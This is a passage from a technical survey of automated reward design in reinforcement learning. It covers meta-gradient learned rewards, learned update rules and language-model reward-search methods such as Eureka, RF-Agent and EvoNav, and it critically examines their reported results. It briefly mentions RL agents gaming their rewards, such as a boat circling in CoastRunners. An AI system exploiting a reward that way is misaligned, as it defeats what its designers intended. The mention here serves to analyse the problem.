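Here α is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The outer loop needs to know how the new policy's true return depends on η. Since η affects J(θ′) only through θ′, the chain rule gives

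dJ(θ′)/dη = ∇J(θ′) · dθ′/dη, where dθ′/dη = α · d/dη[∇J_η(θ)].

∇J(θ′) measures how the true return changes with the policy's updated parameters, and dθ′/dη measures how those parameters change with the reward parameters η. The calculation treats the old θ as a constant because this update did not produce it. The outer loop moves η a small step in the direction of the product of the two factors, and then the policy trains again.

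A two-armed bandit has one state and two actions, so it can be worked by hand. The policy picks arm 1 with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The true reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, so J(θ) = σ(θ). The policy trains only on a learned bonus of η for arm 1, so J_η(θ) = η·σ(θ). Suppose θ = 0, α = 1 and η = 0. The slope of σ at zero is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

1. The update gives θ′ = 0 + 1 × 0.25 × η = 0.25η. With η = 0, the policy stays where it was.
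2. The effect of the bonus on the update is therefore dθ′/dη = 0.25.
3. The slope of the true return at θ′ = 0 is also 0.25.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

We can check this by raising η to 0.1. Then θ′ = 0.025 and the policy picks arm 1 with probability 0.50625. The true return rises by 0.00625, which is 0.1 times the meta-gradient.

The meta-gradient in this example stays positive however large η becomes, because a larger bonus moves the policy further in one update. Any positive η already ranks the arms correctly, but the outer loop would keep raising it, so the reward would in effect act as a learning rate. Three of the four projects described below limit the learned reward to a fixed range, which stops this growth.

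### Planners with adjustable rewards

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), worked with agents like their earlier foragers, which plan a fixed number of steps ahead. These agents have no separate policy to train. The planner converts the reward directly into behaviour, so the reward's parameters act as the policy's parameters, and a policy gradient method can tune them if it can differentiate through the planner. The planner scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted score of the best action that follows. The derivative of this score has the same form, so the agent can easily compute both together. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward parameters converge, typically to a local optimum.

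In the first experiment, the agent foraged for worms that were never more than six steps away. It started with a reward for eating and adjusted this reward during a single life of 5,000 steps. Over 130 trials, it performed significantly better than the same agent with a fixed reward at every planning depth below six. At a depth of six, the agent could always plan as far as the worm, so adjusting the reward offered no benefit.

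A single life of 5,000 steps takes far less experience than an exhaustive search, but the 5,000 steps don't include the runs Sorg and colleagues used to tune the size of the reward updates and another setting separately for each depth.

They also compared two kinds of reward. One was a table with an entry for every combination of observation and action. With this table, agents at every depth approached the best possible performance. The other was a compact formula based on the reward for eating and on how recently the agent had visited a place or taken an action there. Agents using the formula reached the best performance faster than those using the table at depths of three to five, but fell short of it at lower depths.

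The table of rewards could even make up for a false model. When Sorg and colleagues gave agents a map without the walls between the corridors, the agents eventually performed as well as possible, but needed more than ten times as much experience. The agents that planned furthest ahead learned slowest, presumably because they relied most on the map. A theorem in the same paper explains the eventual success by showing that, for any model and any policy, some table of rewards makes the planner follow that policy. However, a reward this flexible is closer to a policy written in a different form than to a description of the task, and it is as large as a policy.

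In Acrobot, the two-part pendulum, the agent had a perfect model but couldn't plan all the way to the goal because there were too many possible states. Adjusting 13 reward weights improved its performance, and planning six steps ahead with the adjusted reward worked better than not planning.

### Rewards for agents that learn

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) used the chain rule above to extend the approach to agents that learn their policies. The policy trains on the sum of the true reward and a learned one, while the reward network trains only on the true reward. Strictly, each change to the reward requires a new run with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reused the old run, giving more weight to the actions that the new policy is more likely to take.

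The experiments covered 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. A2C with the learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 of the games, the learned reward also beat a constant bonus for each step survived.

These figures make the method look better than it is. For each game, Zheng and colleagues searched over six weights for the learned reward and four values of another setting, then plotted the best results. They left plain A2C at its default settings. They also picked games on which A2C left room for improvement.

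A second experiment, on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, is more convincing because the method used the same settings for all of them. The researchers made the task harder by accumulating the true reward and giving it to the agent only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward significantly improved PPO's performance on four bodies and made it worse on Ant.

They then trained policies on the learned reward alone. Compared with policies trained on both rewards, these did about as well for three of the bodies, worse for Hopper, and better for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. So the network had turned a delayed reward into one that arrived at every step and was enough to learn from. This helps only designers who already have a correct reward that is hard to learn from.

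These rewards can't be understood by reading their parameters, as a reward with four weights can. The Atari reward network has about 1.7 million parameters, based on the layer sizes that Zheng and colleagues list. To see what it had learned, they plotted the average reward it gave each action. The reward for most actions varied with the situation, and agents tended to choose the actions with higher rewards. This shows that the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. But a designer could not tell from such a plot whether the reward would lead to unintended behavior, such as a boat going in circles.

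### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method fits a reward to one agent during one training run. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) instead trained a reward network over many lifetimes, each of which began with a random policy and a task drawn from a family of similar tasks. The policy learned only from the network's reward. The network received the whole history of the agent's life, including earlier episodes, and was trained to maximize the total true reward over that life. Because its reward can depend on history, the limits that Abel and colleagues proved for Markov rewards do not apply to it.

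All four tasks were gridworlds. In three of them, the agent could go to objects A, B and C. In Random ABC and Key-Box, A had a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, and these values stayed the same throughout a life.

| Task | Episodes per life | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms: find a hidden goal | 200 | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
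| Random ABC: find the best object | 50 | Trying A and C once each, avoiding B, then keeping to the better one |
| Key-Box: the same, but the agent needs a key first | 5,000 | Fetching the key, then exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC: A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Committing less firmly to the best object shortly before a swap |

The most surprising result is that, a few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the behaviour that was still earning the most true reward. The policy became more random and adapted faster when the values changed. This reward would be hard to design by hand, and a designer who saw only those few episodes would probably mistake it for a bug.

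Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, with or without a bonus added to the true reward for visiting unfamiliar states. In Key-Box, agents trained on the true reward did not learn to open any box. But the baselines began every lifetime with no knowledge of the task, while the reward network had already received 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 lifetimes.

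In a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues also tested the learned reward against RL² and MAML, two methods that carry a policy from one life to the next. RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents already knew how to move around the room. Agents with the learned reward started from random behaviour but eventually reached a similar level. They also outperformed MAML, which learns a policy that can adapt quickly to a new task.

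The learned reward had the advantage over RL² and MAML when the agent changed. In Random ABC, it still worked for agents with reversed controls, agents with four extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with a policy gradient method. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls, and their policies could not be used in the other two cases. The reward transferred because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there.

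In a room of 25 squares, Zheng and colleagues tested only whether a learned reward is useful to a second algorithm. A reward can be useful without being the best one for that algorithm, so their result is compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that the best rewards for one algorithm are seldom the best for another.

### Learning when to trust a bonus

A designer often has a bonus in mind but does not know how far to trust it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, kept the designer's bonus f and learned a weight z for each situation, so that the policy trains on

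r + z(s, a)·f(s, a).

A weight of 1 leaves the bonus as written, 0 removes it, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the return under the true reward r.

In CartPole, the true reward was −1 when the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. Hu and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. In the version with discrete actions, PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps without the bonus and nearly 200 with it. Simply adding the bonus worked about as well as learning its weights, so the method helped little when the bonus was already good.

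They then reversed the bonus, so that it punished straightening the pole. In the version with continuous actions, agents that used the bonus unchanged did badly throughout training. The two best versions of the new method learned negative weights for the bonus and kept the pole up for around 180 steps, close to what PPO had achieved without a bonus. Even with random bonuses between −1 and 1, the best version reached about 170 steps.

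A method that converts any bonus into potential-based form also did badly with the reversed bonus. The shaping theorem does not limit how long the learner takes to find the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports settings where potential-based shaping substantially harms performance, in its review of later work that learns the reward function from a mixture of heuristics and the true reward.

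In their most useful check, Hu and colleagues replaced the weight function with a single number. This simpler method learned faster and better than the full method, both when the bonus was helpful and when it was reversed. The full method did better only when the bonus was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that Hu and colleagues' method needs a useful shaping reward to start with, and proposes a second agent that builds the shaping reward from scratch and learns where to apply it. The objection is too strong, since Hu and colleagues did well even with a reversed bonus. But their method can only rescale the bonus, so it can do nothing in situations where f is zero.

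### Short windows and their costs

A reward may take thousands of updates to have its full effect, but differentiating through all of them is impractical. In their lifetime study, Zheng and colleagues cut the meta-gradient off after five updates. In the Key-Box environment, five updates cover only 80 steps, which is less than the longest possible episode, while the agent's lifetime lasts 5,000 episodes.

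An outer loop that counts returns over a short window favours quick gains. In Random ABC, C is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0, so an agent that knows neither value should go to C. But an agent that tries A in its first episode and C in its second can then keep to the better one, which is worth about 0.40 on average. Trying A first loses 0.25 on average, and the later gains exceed that loss by the end of the fourth episode. An outer loop that counted only the current episode would include the loss but not the gains, and would train the reward to discourage exploring A.

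Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training another network to predict how much true reward the rest of the agent's life would bring, and adding the prediction at the end of each window. When they used the return for the episode instead, the learned rewards did worse in every task except Empty Rooms. The prediction gives an action credit for rewards that come much later, but the meta-gradient still leaves out the effect of the learned reward on policy updates after the fifth. They did not compare different window lengths, so it is unclear how much this omission matters.

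Longer windows need more memory and computation. The usual way to differentiate through a series of updates is to store the intermediate results of each one and work backwards, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the window. One of Hu and colleagues' methods instead carries forward a matrix that records how every policy parameter depends on every reward parameter. This matrix has 25 million entries if the policy and reward networks have 5,000 parameters each, and a trillion if they have a million each.

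Another approach is to differentiate the fully trained policy. In the bandit, that policy always picks arm 1 if η is positive and arm 2 if η is negative, so the true return is flat on both sides of zero and the outer loop gets a zero gradient. At η = 0, every policy is equally good under the learned reward, but their true returns range from 0 to 1, so η does not determine the true return. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this ambiguity, which is that each reward must have a unique best policy or all its best policies must score the same on the true objective.

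A common fix is to add a small reward for acting randomly. With weight τ on this bonus, the best policy in the bandit picks arm 1 with probability σ(η/τ), which rises smoothly with η. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use this property to avoid Hessians, the large matrices of second derivatives that prevent many earlier methods from scaling. They prove that, under mild conditions, the experience needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². However, a method that evaluates only the final policy ignores how much a reward speeds up learning, which was the main benefit in Hungry-Thirsty.

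*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) sets up the same two nested problems for training a language model, but chooses the reward weights with Bayesian optimisation instead of a meta-gradient.

### Learning the whole update rule

The reward is only one part of the rule that updates the policy, and researchers have also used meta-gradients to learn the rest. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) replaced the hand-written update rule with a neural network called Learned Policy Gradient. The agent outputs its policy and a vector of predictions with no predefined meaning, and the network determines how both should change. Training adjusts the network to maximize the reward that agents earn from their environments when they learn by its rule.

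At each step, the network in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) receives the reward, a flag for whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. The network never receives the observation or the action, so the same rule can train agents in different environments.

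*Discovered Policy Optimisation*, which learned one component of a hand-designed family of algorithms, noted that algorithms discovered with minimal built-in structure had not yet outperformed hand-made ones. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) later reported discovered rules that did. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a third-party summary, one of these rules, Disco57, outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, game benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered on a more varied set of environments, did better still. Oh and colleagues found that the agents' predictions had come to capture events such as large rewards in the near future.

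It is still unclear which search method is best for finding such rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between search methods.

A discovered rule might make some reward design unnecessary, since an agent that learns well from a sparse reward needs less shaping. The designer must still supply a reward, because the rule takes it as an input at every step and the search uses the total reward that agents earn to improve the rule. A better rule helps an agent maximise whatever reward it is given, so in CoastRunners an agent maximising the game's points would probably find the lagoon sooner.

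## Experiments in which language models write and revise reward code

Genetic programming produces rewards that a designer can read, unlike Zheng and colleagues' networks, but it changes them at random. Niekum's system had no information that "thirsty" was a more promising input than a random number. Since 2023, researchers have used language models trained on code to propose rewards. Such a model can write a plausible program from a plain-language task description, using variable names as clues. If the simulator's code contains a variable called "fingertip_pos" and the task is to turn an object, the model can write a term that rewards keeping the fingertips near the object. This should greatly reduce the number of training runs that use nonsensical rewards.

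### From templates to whole functions

Early systems required people to prepare a good deal. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt to turn a person's instruction into a template-based description of the motion. A second prompt turns this description into code that chooses and weights reward terms, which researchers must write beforehand for each kind of robot. A planner then works out the robot's movements directly from the reward, so there is no policy to train, and the person can type a correction and try again immediately.

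Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the whole reward function. The prompt contains a compact, hand-written Python summary of the environment. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and revises the code until it works. In an interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and describes what should change.

### Eureka's loop

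Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed most of this preparation and automated the revisions too. Their search works as follows:

1. The prompt contains general instructions, a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that calculates the learner's observations. It leaves out the reference reward. It asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and also lists each component separately.
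2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, writes 16 reward functions independently.
3. The system trains one policy under each function that runs, using PPO, and scores it by the task metric.
4. It keeps the reward with the best score in that round.
5. A program summarises how training went under this reward. It lists the value of every component at regular intervals, with the maximum, mean and minimum, next to the task metric and the length of the episodes. Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*.
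6. The next prompt contains the winning reward, the summary and some general advice. If success stayed near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changed during training, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that component. If one component is much larger than the others, it should scale it down. GPT-4 then writes 16 new functions.

Each search runs for five rounds. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches, which took up to 400 training runs altogether. They trained five more policies with the final reward to measure its performance.

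The summary in step 5 gives this search an advantage over the black-box methods. In the invented example of the four-legged robot, a list of reward B's components would have shown the uprightness bonus near its maximum and forward speed near zero.

In the button-press example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one round of Eureka tested eight rewards, with success rates from 0% to 89%. The search kept the best one, whose components included terms for reaching the button, pressing it and centring. It sent the model a record of how these components had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version. The other seven rewards had no further influence on the search, although each had used a full training run.

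### What the revisions look like

Ma and colleagues print several revisions in full. In one, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and the reward was e^v + e^h, where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. During training, the average of the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. The model correctly noted that the height term had little effect. It changed the terms to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10) and added a penalty for effort, after which the best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

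Together, the two changes make posture matter more, even though one of them divides the height by 10. At the speeds the robot had reached, the new reward is about 350 times less sensitive to speed but only about 30 times less sensitive to height, so posture counts for roughly 12 times as much relative to speed as before.

Another revision was for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The model proposed a penalty for spinning the object at an angular speed ω above 5, but it wrote the penalty as e^(−10(ω−5)). This equals 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and practically nothing at 6, so it penalizes moderate spins but barely affects the reward for fast ones. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 targets in a row, but each score came from a single training run, so the increase may have been due to chance.

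This kind of mistake does little harm to the search, which scores rewards by the policies they produce, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a reward by reading the model's explanation.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks that come with the Isaac Gym simulator, including Ant and Humanoid, and on 20 tasks in which two robot hands manipulate objects such as cups, doors and scissors. They compared its rewards with the reference rewards, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They trained every policy using PPO, with settings tuned to make the reference rewards work well, which should have favoured those rewards.

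The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, but this figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 out of 29, or 83%.

The other headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. For each task, they calculated

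(Eureka's score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|,

where the sparse score comes from training directly on the task metric. A result of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. A few results were extreme, with one reward for opening a cabinet scoring nearly 12, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, a minority of tasks could account for the whole gain. If eight tasks reached the limit of 3 and Eureka exactly matched the human reward on the other 21, the average would be 1.55.

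The comparison also sets one hand-written reward per task against the best of up to 400 candidates, selected using the same metric as the final comparison. That is a reasonable test of whether a search can replace a reference reward, but it does not show that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert. On average, GPT-4's first round of rewards did worse than the human ones, and its rewards overtook them only after several rounds of revision.

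Ma and colleagues also tested Language to Rewards, building its templates partly from components of the human-written rewards. It performed comparably on easy tasks such as balancing a pole. On Humanoid, the Language to Rewards reward printed in their paper did no better than the sparse reward.

Several further experiments changed one part of Eureka at a time:

| Change to Eureka | Result |
|---|---|
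| One round of 32 rewards instead of two rounds of 16 | Worse on both sets of tasks |
| Feedback contains only the task metric | Average score on Isaac Gym 28.6% lower |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | Lower scores, but still level with the human reward or better on most Isaac Gym tasks |
| Search starts from the human reward | Better than both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tried |

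The results for feedback are the most informative, because a designer who plots the components during training can use the same information. The loss was larger on tasks with many variables. Based on the last row, Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward. This fits Sorg and colleagues' experience of choosing weights.

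### Copied, new or mistaken

A language model might do well by repeating reward functions from its training data. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely, because both sets of tasks became public around or after the time GPT-4's training data ended. They also found that most of Eureka's rewards on Isaac Gym correlated only weakly with the human ones. The argument about dates is harder to make for later studies that use newer models on the same tasks, because those models' training data may include the benchmarks and the rewards that Ma and colleagues published.

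Some of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human rewards and still led to better policies. Ma and colleagues take these as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. One of their two printed examples makes this doubtful. This reward, for the same object-turning task, scored 1.45 on the scale where the human reward scores 1. The simulator can encode any orientation in two equivalent ways, and with one of them, the code gives an object in exactly the right orientation the same rotation reward as an object half a turn away.

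The policy could probably learn the task anyway because it also received a bonus for reaching each target. The human rewards for this task and one other include this bonus, and Ma and colleagues added it to Eureka's rewards to make the comparison fair. Eureka's reward seems at least as likely to contain a mistake that the bonus made up for as a new principle. Training a policy on the bonus alone would help to show which it is.

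### Pen spinning and typed feedback

Eureka's best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations under a reward from Eureka. It then continued training under the same reward with a target orientation that moved smoothly around an axis, so following the target meant spinning the pen. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only on random orientations could not complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning task from the start.

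Ma and colleagues present this as a task that manual reward design could not previously solve. But both comparison policies also used Eureka's reward, so the experiment mainly shows the value of splitting the training into two stages, an idea that came from the researchers rather than Eureka. It is unknown how a hand-written reward would have done with the same two stages. The hand was only simulated, though a later extension, DrEureka, applied the method to real robots.

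In another experiment, human feedback replaced both the metric and the automatic summary. The model wrote one reward at a time for the humanoid, and a person watched the result and typed a comment in everyday language. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students a video of this robot and a video of the robot from the best ordinary search. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran more steadily but scored lower on the speed measure that the ordinary search had optimized (5.58 against 7.53).

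### Keeping more than the latest winner

Each of Eureka's rounds builds on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Several later methods keep a record of earlier rounds as well. Their published gains are self-reported and might not hold in a comparison under equal conditions.

REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of rewards divided into groups called islands. The language model creates a new reward by altering one member of an island or combining two, and the new reward joins the island if it scores at least as well as the island's average. To produce the scores, people watch pairs of videos and say which behaviour they prefer, and the system converts their choices into ratings like those used for chess players. It also adds the viewers' criticisms to the prompt. Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve for tasks such as driving,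 where good behaviour is hard to measure. Other researchers usually test an automated version that uses the task metric instead, so their figures for REvolve don't measure the value of human preferences.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree, where each reward's children are revisions of it. To choose which reward to revise next, the search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

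Q + λ·(√(2·ln(N + 1)/n) + v).

Q is a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the reward and its descendants have scored. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child, so the square root favours rewards that the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate matters most early in a difficult task, when nearly every reward scores zero.

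The weight λ shrinks during the search. Suppose reward A has Q = 0.9 after eight visits, reward B has Q = 0.6 after one visit, and their parent has been visited nine times. When λ is 0.5, the formula without v gives 1.28 for A and 1.67 for B, so the search explores B. When λ has fallen to 0.1, it gives 0.98 for A and 0.81 for B, so the search returns to A.

The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the structure, change only the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, study the series of revisions that led to this reward, or write a deliberately different reward. Once the code runs, the model writes a new explanation of it, because the original may not match the code, as the faulty spin penalty shows.

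Gao and colleagues report results for RF-Agent and Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards per search. With GPT-4o as the language model, the average normalised score was 2.68 for RF-Agent and 2.00 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 1.70 and 0.63. They also ran ten of the two-handed tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 512 rewards per search. On three of these, placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks, neither Eureka nor the automated REvolve reached half the success rate of the human rewards. RF-Agent roughly matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards.

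*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three sets of instructions, called roles. The Explorer looks for new kinds of reward terms, the Guardian makes cautious changes to the current best reward, and the Evolver combines two rewards from the pool. The first round uses no roles. After that, the Explorer writes fewer of the 16 candidates each round, from 12 in the second round to none in the fifth.

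On a task with a four-fingered hand, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. A fixed division of the work did worse than the changing one on all four tasks tested. When the task was to pull the cap off a pen, the fixed division succeeded 73% of the time and the changing one 90%. Enlarging the pool from five rewards to 16 cut success on that task to 56%, apparently because the model built on mediocre rewards too often.

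Chang and colleagues' main result is an average normalised score of 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka, when every method uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. One task, opening a cabinet, strongly affects both this average and Gao and colleagues'. Policies trained with the human-written reward succeed at it only about 11% or 12% of the time, so dividing by that reward's small advantage over the sparse reward produces very large scores. The table gives the averages without that task.

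| Comparison | Method | Average over all tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |

The newer methods are still ahead, but by much less, except where the language model was weak. Perhaps a better search matters most when the model's individual proposals are poor. The error margins in both papers come from training five policies under each search's final reward, so they do not measure how much results would vary between searches. Repeating the whole search could easily produce a better or worse reward.

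Results also vary a good deal between papers. On the object-turning task, RF-Agent scored 14.09 in Gao and colleagues' own test with GPT-4o and 7.97 in Chang and colleagues' test with Qwen3-Max. The human reward, which does not depend on a language model, scored 8.56 in one paper and 6.94 in the other, so the training conditions probably differed as well.

### Separating the structure from the weights

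When a language model revises a reward function, it often changes only the numbers, which other tools are better at choosing. Two methods therefore use an optimiser to set the weights.

R* (Li and colleagues, 2025) creates a quarter of each batch of rewards without the language model, by moving a component from one stored reward into another. To set the numbers in each reward, it has the model write small programs that compare pieces of recorded behaviour and pick the better one. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers so that the reward's totals agree with these choices as closely as possible. Muslimani and colleagues' program tuned the weights for Lunar Lander in much the same way, but used comparisons made by a person.

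Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use Bayesian optimisation to set the weights, as Faust and colleagues did, but a language model writes the components. They first generate several rewards with the model and count how many contain nearly the same component. A component that appears in eight of ten rewards gets an uncertainty score of 0.2, and one that appears in a single reward gets 0.9. They reason that a model produces the same component repeatedly on tasks it handles reliably, and that a rare component is more likely to be wrong or usefully new.

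Yang and colleagues' method removes rewards that duplicate others before any training. According to the paper's text, it then tries more sets of weights for rewards with high uncertainty, but the printed algorithm divides the number of trials by the uncertainty, so these rewards get fewer. Yang and colleagues report better rewards and more efficient searches than earlier methods across 35 tasks. Bayesian optimisation still needs a training run for every set of weights it tries, which is the main burden of tuning weights.

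### Screening rewards before full training

CARD (Sun and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid training under bad rewards. It stores trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward gives successful trajectories higher returns than failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD sends the reward back to the language model. Knox and colleagues proposed much the same check for human designers. CARD can apply it automatically because the task metric has already labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure.

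Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, go further for a robot that has to cross a crowded space without hitting anyone. Their search has three stages:

- For ten generations, the language model writes and recombines eight rewards without training any policies. A program scores each reward by comparing its ranking of recorded trajectories with a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. The recordings cover 100 scenes with ten trajectories each.
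- For 16 rounds, a small policy trains briefly under each reward, and the model revises the reward according to the results.
- For three rounds, a full-sized policy trains for ten million steps under each reward. This makes 24 full training runs in all, compared with up to 80 in one of Eureka's original searches.

Zhao and colleagues report the following results for the more unpredictable of two kinds of simulated crowd. They obtained the figures for Eureka and CARD by running both methods themselves.

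| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| EvoNav, first stage only | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| EvoNav, first two stages | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| EvoNav, all three stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

EvoNav's low-compute stages accounted for most of the improvement in the success rate. The compute-heavy third stage hardly changed the success rate but replaced some collisions with timeouts, which most people would consider an improvement. EvoNav's search began with a simplified version of the hand-written reward, which gave it a head start.

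The robot also became more intrusive by one of Zhao and colleagues' secondary measures. The share of time it spent in places where people were about to walk rose from 4.2 with the hand-written reward to 7.7 with EvoNav's. The first-stage rule did not include this measure. Their case study nevertheless describes the robot as keeping farther away from groups of people.

Screening works only if rewards that do well in the tests that use less compute also do well in full training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that the scores have a similar distribution in all three stages, but stages with identical distributions could still rank the rewards in completely different orders. There is some reason for concern, because the second stage trains its small policies with A2C and the third uses PPO, and Booth and colleagues found that rewards often ranked differently under these two algorithms.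 The good results suggest that the screening did no serious damage here, but it may have thrown out rewards that would have done even better.

Other methods keep all the training runs but try to shorten them. ROSKA starts each new policy from a mixture of the best previous policy and a random one. LaRes lets agents with different rewards share their experience by recalculating the reward for every stored step. As with Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents, the final reward may not be enough to train a new policy from scratch. LIMEN extends the search by having the model write code for the learner's observations as well as its reward. This could help with tasks like the two-room example, where changing the reward alone is not enough.

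### Replacing the metric with a judge

Most of these methods need a task metric that a program can calculate. RDA (Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model first divides the instruction into subtasks, which for opening a drawer might be reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling. It then uses still frames from a video of each trained policy to score every subtask, and the search keeps the reward with the highest average score. Between rounds, the system can revise the list of subtasks as well as the reward.

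Lee and colleagues developed RDA because a policy that reaches the goal can score well on a single success rate even if it ignores part of the instruction. A robot told to open a drawer by its handle would succeed under an ordinary metric even if it pried the drawer open from the side. Scoring each subtask could catch this if the difference is visible in the frames. The designer no longer has to program a metric, but the instruction has to include everything that matters, and somebody has to check the judge's scores.

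## Comparisons of search methods under equal conditions

Most papers that introduce a new method of searching for reward functions report that it beats earlier ones. Their results are hard to compare because the papers also differ in language model, simulator, learner and feedback. Other researchers have since run several methods under the same conditions or repeated Eureka with different models. In these tests, many of the reported differences between methods shrink or reverse.

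### What the original papers can settle

Some of the original papers matched conditions across methods. Gao and colleagues tested the same number of rewards for Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, and Chang and colleagues used the same language model to write the rewards for every method. The table gives average scores from both papers on the scale where the human-written reward scores 1. The averages exclude the cabinet task, which distorts them.

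| Test | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 |

The ranking of Eureka and REvolve varies from row to row. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's average by 0.36, more than twice RF-Agent's lead over Eureka when both used GPT-4o. A new method that uses a newer model can therefore score much better than Eureka's published results even if its search is no better.

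Equal numbers of training runs can also be misleading. *MLREF* (2026), which tests another method that uses a language model, gave Eureka and RF-Agent 80 training runs each. It ran its own method three times on every task and kept the best reward. If it ran the other two only once, its own method had three times as many chances to find a good reward.

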